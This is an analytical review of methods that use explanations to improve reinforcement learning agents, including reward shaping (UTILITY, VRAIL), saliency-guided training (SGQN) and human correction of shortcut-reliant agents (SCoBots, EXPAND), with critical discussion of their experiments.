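Adding rewards can easily change what the agent ought to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for heading towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping avoids this problem. It assigns each state a potential Φ(s), for example how close the drone is to its goal, and adds to the reward for every step:

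F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0 in state A and 1 in state B, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9, and moving back gives −1. The second reward is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip totals 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A plain bonus for every move towards B would have rewarded the drone for going back and forth.

The same cancellation happens along any path, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Over an endless episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. The proof requires the potential to be bounded, and in tasks that end, the potential of the final state must not depend on the agent's last action (researchers usually set it to zero). Ng and colleagues also proved that if nothing is known about the environment, no other shaping reward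 of this general kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

UTILITY's shaping term generally doesn't have this form, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and Zhu change the target deliberately. They compare the agent to a biased machine that receives r and produces a policy suited to r̂, and they look for a different input that makes it produce a policy suited to r. UTILITY's safety therefore depends on the outer level working. Unlike even a useless potential, a bad θ can change which policy is best, and only measurements of the true reward will reveal this. But the invariance theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and an agent stuck in a local optimum may still never find it.

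The theorem also shows that the agent's behaviour doesn't determine a unique high-level explanation. If r̂ fits the agent's behaviour, then r̂ plus any potential term fits it too, because both have the same best policies. Even for an agent that makes no mistakes, inverse reinforcement learning could return r plus a potential term. The difference r − r̂ would then look like a misunderstanding, even though the agent had none.

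Liu and Zhu have their own optimality theorem, but it is much weaker in practice than in theory. Under the theorem, the true return approaches the best possible value if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the step sizes are small enough, and the outer and middle loops run for an unlimited number of iterations. The proof also lets the shaped reward grow without limit, although the convergence result it builds on assumes a bounded reward. Their robots have continuous states and actions, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For such cases, Liu and Zhu prove only that the search approaches a point where small changes in θ no longer help, which may be another local optimum.

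### Results with delayed rewards

Liu and Zhu test UTILITY on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each episode lasts 100 steps, and the robots receive their accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The base agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as a high return, until they stopped improving. All scores are averages over five random seeds. They cannot be compared with the scores for the same robots in the RICE experiments because the episodes here are short.

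| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent (SAC) | 383 | 193 | 135 | 68 |
| RICE | 456 | 233 | 177 | 77 |
| Constraint only | 422 | 210 | 176 | 75 |
| Learned shaping without r − r̂ | 611 | 255 | 191 | 77 |
| Shaping only, with r − r̂ | 696 | 289 | 211 | 88 |
| UTILITY (shaping and constraint) | 716 | 318 | 243 | 106 |

UTILITY scores highest on all four robots. RICE leaves the agent with the same sparse reward, while UTILITY's learned shaping reward can give it feedback at every step. The advantage doesn't depend entirely on the reward being delayed, because UTILITY also did better on HalfCheetah when the robots received their reward at every step. It raised the score from 686 to 824, while RICE raised it to 701.

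Most of the improvement comes from the shaping. The constraint alone adds little, and on every robot except Walker2d its gain is smaller than the base agent's standard deviation. Liu and Zhu say this is because shaping can change the reward everywhere, whereas the constraint affects the policy only around a few actions.

The row without r − r̂ comes from a test in the paper's appendix and matters most for judging the explanation. In this test, the agent scores 611 on HalfCheetah with a shaping reward that the outer level learns without r̂, which gives 228 of UTILITY's 333 points of improvement. The two explanations together account for the remaining 32%. Their share is about half on Hopper and Walker2d and 76% on Ant, though Ant's total gain is only 38 points. With rewards at every step, the share ranges from 51% to 82%.

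The evidence that r − r̂ alone raises scores is suggestive but not conclusive. It adds 85 points on HalfCheetah, more than twice the standard deviation of either score. On Ant it adds 11, with standard deviations of about 9 and 6. Five seeds is a small sample, but scores rose on all four robots under both kinds of reward.

It is slightly puzzling that r − r̂ helps. Liu and Zhu say that learning a reward from scratch is difficult because there are so many possible functions, but the formula hardly narrows the choice. Because θ can take a different value for every state and action, it can produce any shaped reward wherever r and r̂ differ. The formula more likely affects the search, since the same change in θ alters the reward most where the gap between r and r̂ is widest.

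Leaving out r − r̂ is also a weaker test than randomising it. In the delayed tasks, the true reward is zero on 19 of every 20 steps, so on those steps r − r̂ equals −r̂, which varies from state to state while r does not. Some other varying signal might help the search too. A fairer control would use an r̂ inferred from a different agent, or one with its values shuffled among states.

Liu and Zhu did run a test of this kind for the constraint. They kept the method but penalised the critical states that RICE identifies instead of the misleading actions that their own method identifies. All four robots then scored lower than with Liu and Zhu's list, and all except Walker2d did worse than the base agent, with HalfCheetah scoring 369. The content of the list clearly matters here, but RICE's states are a weak baseline. As Liu and Zhu acknowledge, critical states may be the ones that earn the agent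 its reward, so penalising them should do harm. A list of random actions would do less damage, and the constraint's advantage over it might be small.

### Explanations or value estimates?

One could object that UTILITY explains nothing and only renames standard quantities. This is largely right for the low-level explanation. Reinforcement learning algorithms routinely compare an action's Q with that of the alternatives, and Liu and Zhu justify their constraint with the ordinary policy improvement theorem, by which switching to actions with a higher Q improves a policy. The constraint is therefore close to one more round of normal learning. UTILITY does add a careful estimate of Q for one fixed policy, from many runs, whereas SAC has to estimate Q for a policy that keeps changing. If the constraint helps, it may be only because these value estimates are better.

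The objection is weaker against r̂, which adds new information because standard training never computes a reward that would justify the agent's failure. Still, r̂ redescribes what the agent does without identifying the cause. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) tries to trace a language model's response back to its training data. It collects the training examples most similar to the response until it can represent the response as a weighted combination of them. This gives researchers something they could correct in the data, although similarity alone doesn't prove that those examples caused the response.

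UTILITY is still just as useful as a training method, since a familiar quantity can show where an agent goes wrong. The scores are good evidence that two-level reward shaping works, but much weaker evidence that knowing *why* an agent fails helps to improve it.

Liu and Zhu's measure of fidelity makes this harder to settle. They count an explanation as correct if the agent's return rises after training with it, then cite the higher returns of the constraint-only and shaping-only versions as proof of high fidelity. This is circular if the question is whether correct explanations improve agents, because the measure defines correctness as improvement. The random image maps that Shrestha and colleagues tested would also have counted as correct by this measure.

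The outer level makes the problem worse. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, it produced a gain from advice that was exactly backwards, so a rising score doesn't show that the original signal pointed in the right direction. It is better to compare different explanations under the same training method, as Liu and Zhu do with RICE's states, but this still measures usefulness rather than correctness. To measure correctness, researchers could train an agent on a reward with a known flaw and check whether r̂ reveals the flaw. They could also replace a single misleading action with the recommended one and check whether the return rises by about l. Neither test requires retraining with the explanation.

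### VRAIL and "Explain to Gain"

In *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025), the explanation is explicitly a value estimate. The agent drives a taxi around a small grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. After each stage of training, a simple model learns to predict the value of a state from 19 features. The model's weights serve as the explanation, and its predictions become the potential Φ for the next stage. In the linear version, the feature with the largest weight is having the passenger in the taxi, a sensible subgoal.

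The ordinary agent, a deep Q-network, learned the task in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when it used the linear model and 9 of 10 when it used a quadratic one. These differences are too small to mean much. If two of the twenty runs with the ordinary and linear versions failed by chance, both failures would fall in the ordinary group about 24% of the time. The linear version was slightly slower than the ordinary agent. The method "didn't work well at all" when Kim and colleagues removed most of the intermediate rewards, even though shaping should be most useful when rewards are rare.

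Kim and colleagues cite the invariance theorem as a guarantee, but the theorem assumes a fixed potential, and theirs changes after every stage. A later theorem by Devlin and Kudenko allows changing potentials if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that even meeting this condition doesn't guarantee the best policy in the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates. Kim and colleagues also ran a version with a frozen potential, which fits the original theorem better. That version succeeded in 5 of 5 runs, compared with 4 of 5 for the ordinary agent.

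VRAIL's explanation may not add much, for another reason. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping with a fixed potential amounts to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. Shaping a new agent with an old agent's values then mainly gives the new agent a head start. The equivalence isn't exact for neural networks, but it is a reason to compare VRAIL with an agent that just inherits the old values.

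*Explain to Gain*, by Quintana-Amate and colleagues, adjusts settings of the learning algorithm, including how much the agent explores, instead of changing the reward. It bases these adjustments on simple measures computed during training, such as how much an outcome differs from the agent's expectation, or the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. Exploration normally declines on a fixed schedule, but here it rose and fell in waves, increasing when the agent met a surprising or risky state.

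The tests used the taxi task and CartPole, the pole-balancing task. IET's *exploration vs exploitation*, written by a member of the Airbus team behind the work, reports that the best configurations learned faster and more consistently than the fixed schedule. Not every combination of measures helped, and the best one depended on the task and the algorithm. Picking the best configuration after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gain. Comparison with a schedule that has random waves of the same size would show whether the agent benefits from exploring at the right moments or just from exploring again later in training.

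Both tasks are tiny, since the taxi task has only 500 states, few enough to list in a table, and each CartPole state consists of four numbers. An agent can try nearly everything in such environments, so they hardly test whether an explanation can direct a search through a large space. The best reason to use them would be that running hundreds of seeds and several random controls takes little compute.

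## Training an agent on maps of where it looks (SGQN)

UTILITY computes its explanations once, before retraining starts. Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), a method by Bertoin and colleagues, recompute theirs throughout training from the network being trained. These explanations are saliency maps, used to help an agent that learns from images keep working when its surroundings look different.

Such agents often learn to rely on cues that hold only in training. Suppose the drone steers by camera, and a red poster always hangs next to the goal. The drone may learn to fly towards the poster, and will earn full reward as long as the poster stays there. Researchers call this observational overfitting. The usual remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, for example with different colours or a photograph blended over the scene. SGQN combines augmentation with a mask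 made from the agent's own saliency map.

### From a gradient to a mask

The map starts from the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to each pixel. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises Q for the drone's next move from 0.80 to 0.82, the derivative for that pixel is about 2. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels. Bertoin and colleagues use a variant called guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during this pass.

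SGQN then selects the pixels with the highest values in the map, using a mask M_ρ that is 1 for these pixels and 0 for all others. With ρ = 0.95, the mask keeps the top 5%, or about 350 pixels in an 84 by 84 image. For two tasks with small moving parts, Bertoin and colleagues kept only the top 2%.

They chose these thresholds after a quick look at the masks that different values produced. So the method partly reflects a person's idea of what the agent should rely on, even though the maps come from the agent. The choice matters somewhat. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, keeping 5% instead of 2% lowered the score on the hardest test from 569 to 457.

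### Two extra losses

The first loss makes Q agree on the full image and the masked one:

L_C = average of [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M_ρ, a)]²

The symbol ⊙ means that the image is multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, which blackens everything outside the mask. If Q is 0.8 for the full image and 0.5 for the masked one, the loss L_C is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Training can reduce L_C by making Q depend less on the blackened pixels. SGQN trains the value function to minimise L_Q + λL_C, where L_Q is the ordinary loss, based on the environment reward, and λ sets the weight of L_C. L_Q is needed because a network that gave every image the same value would have an L_C of zero.

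The second loss makes the network predict its own map. An encoder f turns each image into a list of features, from which other parts of the network compute Q and the action. SGQN attaches a predictor P that tries to reconstruct the mask from the features. The predictor gets the features of an altered image τ(s), with a random photograph blended in, but the correct answer is the mask of the original:

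L_SL = average of BCE[P(f(τ(s)), a), M_ρ(Q, s, a)]

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. If a pixel belongs to the mask, the penalty is 0.11 when the predicted probability of this is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to preserve the location of the important pixels even when a photograph partly covers the scene.

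Bertoin and colleagues describe the interplay of the two losses as a virtuous circle:

1. L_C makes Q depend on fewer pixels, so the saliency map becomes sharper.
2. The sharper map is a cleaner label for the predictor.
3. Cleaner labels train the encoder to produce features that survive a change of background.
4. Q, computed from these features, depends less on the background, which improves the next map.

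### Testing on video backgrounds

The main experiments use five simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. A two-legged walker has to stand or walk, a cup has to catch a ball on a string, a cart has to swing up a pole, and a finger has to spin an object. The agents trained for 500,000 steps in front of a fixed background. Bertoin and colleagues then tested them, without further training, with videos as the background. The videos replace only the background in the easy test, but also the ground and shadows in the hard test. The maximum score is 1,000.

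| Method | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 286 | 125 |
| SODA | 836 | 430 |
| SVEA | 836 | 468 |
| SGQN | 906 | 748 |

All four methods build on soft actor-critic. SODA trains the encoder to produce similar features for an image and its altered copy, and SVEA trains Q to give both the same value. SGQN scored highest on every task in both tests, except the standing walker on the easy test, where it scored 955 and SVEA scored 966. On the hard test, its lead ranged from 104 points for the standing walker to 513 for the finger.

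Removing one loss at a time gives a first idea of where the gain comes from:

| Training | Training background | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With L_C | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With L_SL | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

On the hard test, L_C alone adds 236 points and L_SL alone adds 249, but together they add 621. That is 136 points more than the sum of their separate gains, as expected if each loss made the other more effective. The surplus is largest for the cup, where each loss alone adds about 100 points and both together add 681.

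A surplus could come from better maps, but it could also come from combining masks with augmentation, since L_SL is the only one of the two losses that uses altered images. Bertoin and colleagues also tested SVEA and SODA together, which resembles using SGQN's two losses without the saliency maps. This combination scored only 401 on the hard test, less than either method alone, so adding extra losses isn't enough. But the comparison changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of the maps.

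### When the first maps are wrong

A new network has random weights, so its first saliency maps are essentially random too. SGQN uses them as masks from the start, which could teach the agent to rely on the wrong pixels. Bertoin and colleagues argue that these early masks are harmless. The top values of a random map are scattered all over the image, and neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so the selected pixels probably still show enough of the scene to estimate Q. Minimising L_Q then keeps moving Q towards the right values. Many versions of Q fit the training images equally well, and L_C only helps to choose among them.

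This is a reasonable argument that bad first maps won't stop the agent from learning its task, but it doesn't show that later maps will settle on the right pixels. In the drone example, if Q depends on the poster, the map marks the poster and the mask keeps it. Q is then similar for the full and masked images, so L_C is low. The predictor can still find the poster under a half-transparent photograph, so L_SL is low too. The reward is high because the poster hangs next to the goal. Training therefore doesn't correct the mistake, and the circle sharpens the agent's focus on the poster instead of the goal.

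The DeepMind tests are a mild version of this problem. A background that never changes during training gives no information about which state is better, so Q can ignore it without losing accuracy. A cue that correlates with the reward is harder to ignore. To test for a self-confirming loop, researchers could add such a cue during training, remove it afterwards, and compare SGQN with an agent trained without maps.

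Bertoin and colleagues checked their maps with two methods that they had kept out of training, citing Goodhart's law. One of these methods covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. On the two tasks shown, the maps from these methods also lay mostly on the body that the agent controls, while other agents' maps spread into the background. This is decent evidence that SGQN's maps don't just look better under the method used in training. But the check can't show that relying on the poster is a mistake, because every accurate method would mark the poster if the agent relied on it.

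### Saliency maps as explanations of agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers conclude from saliency maps of agents. They collected 46 claims based on such maps from 90 papers. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey et al. then tested three hypotheses based on saliency maps by changing the state of an Atari game and recomputing the map.

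In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained agents are often said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the map was bright around the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, the bright area faded if the wall moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. The map depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which doesn't fit an agent that has learned to recognise tunnels in general.

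The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The map marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The map showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it. In the third test, measurements showed no substantial link between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the map, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter. Moving the enemies also made almost no difference.

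Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent and forming hypotheses, but can't explain its behaviour without experiments. Yet *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the typical study as one where researchers inspect a few maps from a single agent by eye.

These results don't directly refute SGQN. A gradient correctly describes how Q responds to a tiny change in a pixel. The problem in Atrey and colleagues' examples arises when a person interprets bright pixels as a concept such as "aiming at the tunnel", which SGQN never does. But the results are evidence against assuming that the mask shows what causes good behaviour. In Amidar, SGQN's mask would probably have kept the displayed score, and L_C would have trained the agent to rely on it.

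### Can a map help without being right?

Shrestha and colleagues found that random image maps improved accuracy as much as human ones did, so a map can be a useful regulariser (something that curbs overfitting) without being a good explanation. Masking most of an image might work like other forms of noise, by keeping the network from depending on any particular detail.

One comparison suggests that something like this could be happening in SGQN. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked how well each agent's salient pixels matched the regions that matter for the task, using images from the hard test. SGQN's F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.463, and SVEA's was 0.462. A second measure favoured SGQN slightly, at 0.862 against 0.833. Yet SGQN's reward on that test is about 280 points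 higher. If SGQN succeeds because its agent looks in the right places, one would expect a larger gap between its maps and SVEA's on these measures.

One could settle this by training SGQN with random masks of the same size, or with each image's mask swapped for another image's, and comparing the scores. Bertoin and colleagues report no such run, and nobody else seems to have published one. The comparison is more important because Bertoin and colleagues themselves argue, when discussing the first maps, that a random mask keeps enough information for learning Q. A useful third version would take the exact outline of the body from the simulator. If this did much better than the agent's own maps, errors in those maps would be reducing the agent's reward.

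The nearest substitute comes from behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations and there is no reward. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, blend unrelated pictures into the training images. A saliency map decides how much of each pixel to keep, so the important regions stay visible. In the control version, a constant replaces the map and every pixel keeps half its strength. The table gives the success rate that a robot loses, compared with the baseline in familiar surroundings, when distracting objects appear or the background changes:

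| Augmentation | Simulation | Real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random cropping only | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Blending with a constant | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Blending guided by the map | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The constant alone gives about 80% of the improvement in both settings, and the map adds the rest. The map helps most against distracting objects. In one comparison across three simulated tasks, it cut the loss caused by distractors from 0.31 to 0.06, but the loss caused by new backgrounds only from 0.21 to 0.13.

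Part of this fifth may come from a difference in how strongly the two versions alter the images, rather than from what the map shows. The unrelated picture covers unimportant regions more heavily with the map than with the constant. Zhuang and colleagues could have separated these effects by testing a shuffled map, which alters the image just as much but in the wrong places.

A random mask might also be harmful. In a robotic lifting task in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hiding a random 10% of image patches during training raised the success rate from 34.2% to 39.8%, but hiding 40% lowered it to 19.8%. SGQN hides at least 95% of pixels. The two cases aren't quite comparable, since hiding whole patches can conceal an entire object, while hiding scattered pixels rarely does, and SGQN also trains Q on the full image. But if random masks of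 SGQN's size did hurt performance, that would be good evidence that the location of the pixels matters.

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) used human-drawn saliency maps to train the visual part of an agent. The agent succeeded nearly twice as often on real-robot tasks as one trained without saliency information. This comparison doesn't show whether human maps would work better than the agent's own in SGQN's losses.

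### Re-tests by other groups

In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023) reran SGQN to compare it with their own method, which also masks the image but doesn't use a saliency map. A small extra network dims pixels before the agent sees them, and it learns which ones to dim only from the ordinary Q-learning error. This network adds 0.2% to the number of weights, while SGQN's predictor adds 25%.

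The next table compares hard-test scores on the five shared tasks. The first column comes from a version of the original experiment that repeats each action for four time steps, as Grooten and colleagues did.

| Task | SGQN, original | SGQN, re-run | SVEA, re-run | MaDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 739 | 718 | 526 | 504 |
| Walker, standing | 851 | 606 | 847 | 920 |
| Ball in cup | 782 | 687 | 327 | 758 |
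| Pole swing-up | 526 | 488 | 453 | 619 |
| Finger | 540 | 554 | 154 | 358 |
| Average | 688 | 611 | 461 | 632 |

The original result mostly holds up. Three of the five scores are close to the published ones, and SGQN still beats SVEA by 150 points. The exception is the standing walker, where SGQN averaged only 694 even on the training background, and scores varied widely between runs. In some runs the agent apparently never learned to stand properly, a training failure that has little to do with new backgrounds. Largely because of this task, SGQN also scored lower than SVEA on the easy test, with 778 points against 845 over six tasks.

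MaDi's average is slightly higher than SGQN's, although MaDi's masks come from the reward alone. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent needs an explanation of itself to ignore distractions. However, SGQN does much better on the walking and finger tasks, and it had the highest average on a test that changes the camera angle and the body's colour as well as the background (473, compared with 459 for MaDi).

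The DeepMind tasks suit SGQN because a single body stands out against a background that doesn't matter. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared it with other methods in more varied settings, and no method was best in all of them. SGQN was ineffective in indoor navigation, where the agent has a first-person view of a room full of objects and can't see its own body. It also did less well in simulated driving, and when a walking robot was nearly the same colour as its surroundings. But it was almost the only method that still worked when the camera position changed greatly in a robotic hand task. Yuan and colleagues credit the saliency maps with making the agent more aware of the shape and position of objects, though they didn't test this explanation.

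Robot-arm results are inconsistent. Bertoin and colleagues found that SGQN beat SVEA on average in both of their tasks, but SGQN did far worse than the other methods in one of the six test scenes. In three tasks that Sun and colleagues ran, SGQN averaged 42.0 on the hard test and SVEA averaged 46.7. Both studies used too few tasks and scenes to show much about robot arms in general.

### Successors, and where the map comes from

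Sun and colleagues' own method, SCPL, builds most directly on SGQN. It applies L_C to altered images as well as original ones, each with its own map, and trains the policy to choose similar actions for both. It averages 853 on the hard DeepMind test, compared with the 747 that Bertoin and colleagues reported for SGQN, so SGQN is no longer the best method on that benchmark.

SCPL also casts some doubt on the virtuous circle, because it has no predictor and never trains the network to reproduce its own map. It scored 733 with only the part that trains Q on original, altered and masked images. Steps 2 and 3 of the circle may therefore be unnecessary if the agent gets altered images in some other way. Sun and colleagues didn't test random masks either, so how much the map's content matters is just as uncertain in SCPL.

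Other successors keep the gradient map but use it differently. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the top-ranked pixels to guide an encoder during pretraining, before the agent has a task. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) instead learns separate models of foreground and background, but it still needs a guess at how much of the image is foreground. For the walking task, guesses between 4% and 8% worked about equally well, while much smaller ones gave inaccurate masks.

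A more basic change is to take the map from a source that the agent's training can't alter. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train a driving agent, the teacher, and freeze it. They then train a second agent, the student, from scratch, using the teacher's attribution maps to control changes to the student's training images. The changes affect colour, texture and lighting, mostly in regions that hardly influence the teacher's steering, and begin only once the student can drive reasonably well. The student learns mainly from the environment reward, with the teacher as a stabilising reference.

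This avoids the random first maps and prevents the student from altering the map to suit itself. But if the teacher relies on the poster, its map will protect the poster in every image the student sees. Yao and colleagues report that the student travelled further than agents trained with random visual changes, in simulation and on small real vehicles. This comparison is closer than most to a random-explanation control, but the random changes differ from the guided ones in type as well as location.

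Maps can also come from a model trained on other data. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) takes masks from a general image-segmentation model and trains the agent's model of its environment to reconstruct only the relevant regions. Like SGQN, it trains a predictor of its masks, but performance dropped significantly when the predictor's errors were used to update the rest of the network. In SGQN, the same kind of training produced much of the gain, so learning to predict a mask isn't always good for an agent's features.

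*AutoFocus-IL* (2025), an imitation learning method, gets its maps from a vision-language model and penalises activity in the agent's network outside the marked regions. Such a model could in principle identify a poster as irrelevant to reaching a goal, which no map computed from the drone's own gradients can show. The model could also mark the wrong regions in an unfamiliar task, and the penalty would then train the agent to ignore something it needs.

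## Human correction of agents that rely on the wrong cue

A person who knows the drone's task can tell that the poster is irrelevant. Discovering that the drone relies on the poster is harder, because its score may be excellent. In Pong, agents similarly learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball and still won easily.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore do well by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the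 ball flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with SCoBots, agents whose decisions have to pass through a layer of readable concepts, called a concept bottleneck. They build a SCoBot in four steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and colour. (In the experiments, a program read these from the game's memory.)
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
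3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, using PPO and the environment reward.
4. A decision tree learns to imitate the network and replaces it.

The finished agent makes each decision by following a path through the tree. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because it is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. In Pong, the path showed that the agent chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

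One path through the tree explains only one decision, while a shortcut is a habit that shows up across many episodes. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that explainable reinforcement learning had no formal definition of behaviour in this sense, and they propose one. Delfosse and colleagues tested for the habit by making the opponent invisible but letting it go on playing, so the ball moved as before. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which have no concept layer. The experiment confirmed the hypothesis drawn from the SCoBots' tree and showed that it also held for ordinary deep agents.

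Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. The earlier *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that a strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, and concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. The two studies examined different agents, so both sets of maps may be accurate. But, as with the displayed score in Amidar, a map that marks the opponent's paddle as important doesn't show how the agent uses it.

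*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that its Pong agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, so Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate when they call the shortcut previously unknown. The agents in the 2021 paper often reached the winning score of 21 against an opponent that always tracked the ball, but did no better than random against one that tracked it only part of the time.

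To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it without that information. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21, and random play gets −20.7:

| Agent | Normal Pong | Invisible opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep agent | 16.4 | about random |
| SCoBot | 17.2 | about random |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | still able to play |

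In the normal game, the correction changed the score by 0.3 points, much less than the standard deviation of either score (almost 2 points). The environment reward therefore gives no reason to prefer the corrected agent. The shortcut is a mistake only if the agent should also cope with other opponents, and a person has to decide that.

The corrected agent was almost certain to pass the test with the invisible opponent, because it never receives the opponent's position and so its input is the same in both versions of the game. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agent plays well in general, but it does show the main advantage of this kind of correction, which is that the agent can't use an input it doesn't receive. An agent trained with a penalty on its saliency map might learn to keep using the cue despite the penalty. The corrected agent could only infer the opponent's position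 from other concepts, and the best of these is the ball, which the designers wanted it to follow.

### When the designers guess wrong

Delfosse and colleagues also removed concepts they considered unimportant in eight other Atari games, which sometimes lowered the agents' scores. In Boxing, the agent with the full list scored 97.1, and the one with the shortened list scored 69.0. The shortened list left out the boxers' previous positions and speeds, so the agent may have had trouble telling which way its opponent was moving.

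In Kangaroo, the agents' mistake came from the reward itself. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to do that. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the baby, after which the agent completed the level. They overruled the environment reward and took their idea of success from the game's documentation.

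Delfosse and colleagues knew what they wanted the agent to do in Skiing, but needed two attempts to correct it. The game gives its reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end, so they added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, which rode in circles. Adding a reward for speed solved this. The agent then scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human player.

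Concepts also have to exist before anyone can remove or reward them. For example, the SCoBots' list of objects can't represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so a tree built on that list couldn't show that an agent had misunderstood the maze.

### Marking what matters in the image (EXPAND)

Most agents that learn from images have no list of objects, so a person can't correct them by deleting the wrong one. Guan, Verma and colleagues developed EXPAND for such agents in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Every few episodes, a person watches a recording of the agent, labels some of its actions as good or bad, and marks the parts of the image that matter for the decision. An object detector suggests boxes and a tracker moves them from frame to frame, so in a driving game the person mainly has to deselect irrelevant cars. Each label and its boxes apply to every frame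 shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the person responded.

In EXPAND, the person gives an explanation of the task. This explanation doesn't show what the agent currently relies on, so EXPAND can correct an agent's reliance on a wrong cue without anyone having identified that cue.

The agent still learns from the environment reward through ordinary Q-learning, but with two extra losses. One of them uses the labels. If the person calls action a good, the loss is:

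L_A = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose the agent values braking at 0.6 and accelerating at 0.8. If the person labels braking as good, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the agent values braking at least as highly as any other action. If the agent prefers an action that the person labels as bad, training pushes that action's value below the best alternative by a fixed margin. EXPAND computes this loss on the original image and on copies with everything outside the boxes blurred.

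The other loss makes the agent insensitive to the blurred regions:

L_I = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|

Here f(s) is a blurred copy, and the average covers all actions and several strengths of blur. This loss is almost the same as SGQN's, except that a person supplies the mask, which SGQN computes automatically. In the drone's case, the person would leave the poster outside the boxes, and training would make Q depend on it less.

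In most of the experiments, trained agents supplied the labels and hand-written code marked the relevant objects, in place of a person. In Pong and a simple taxi game, EXPAND reached a near-optimal policy with 35% fewer environment steps than methods that use only labels. In the driving game Enduro, it needed 80,000 steps to reach a score that a rival method reached in 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than training with labels alone.

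Guan and colleagues then tested EXPAND with human trainers on Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of human time per run. Trainers who only labelled actions gave 2,405 labels on average. Those who also marked the image gave 2,026, about 16% fewer, but their agents still learned considerably better. The test was small, with one game and three runs per method, but it held human time constant, which is probably the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to collect such marks.

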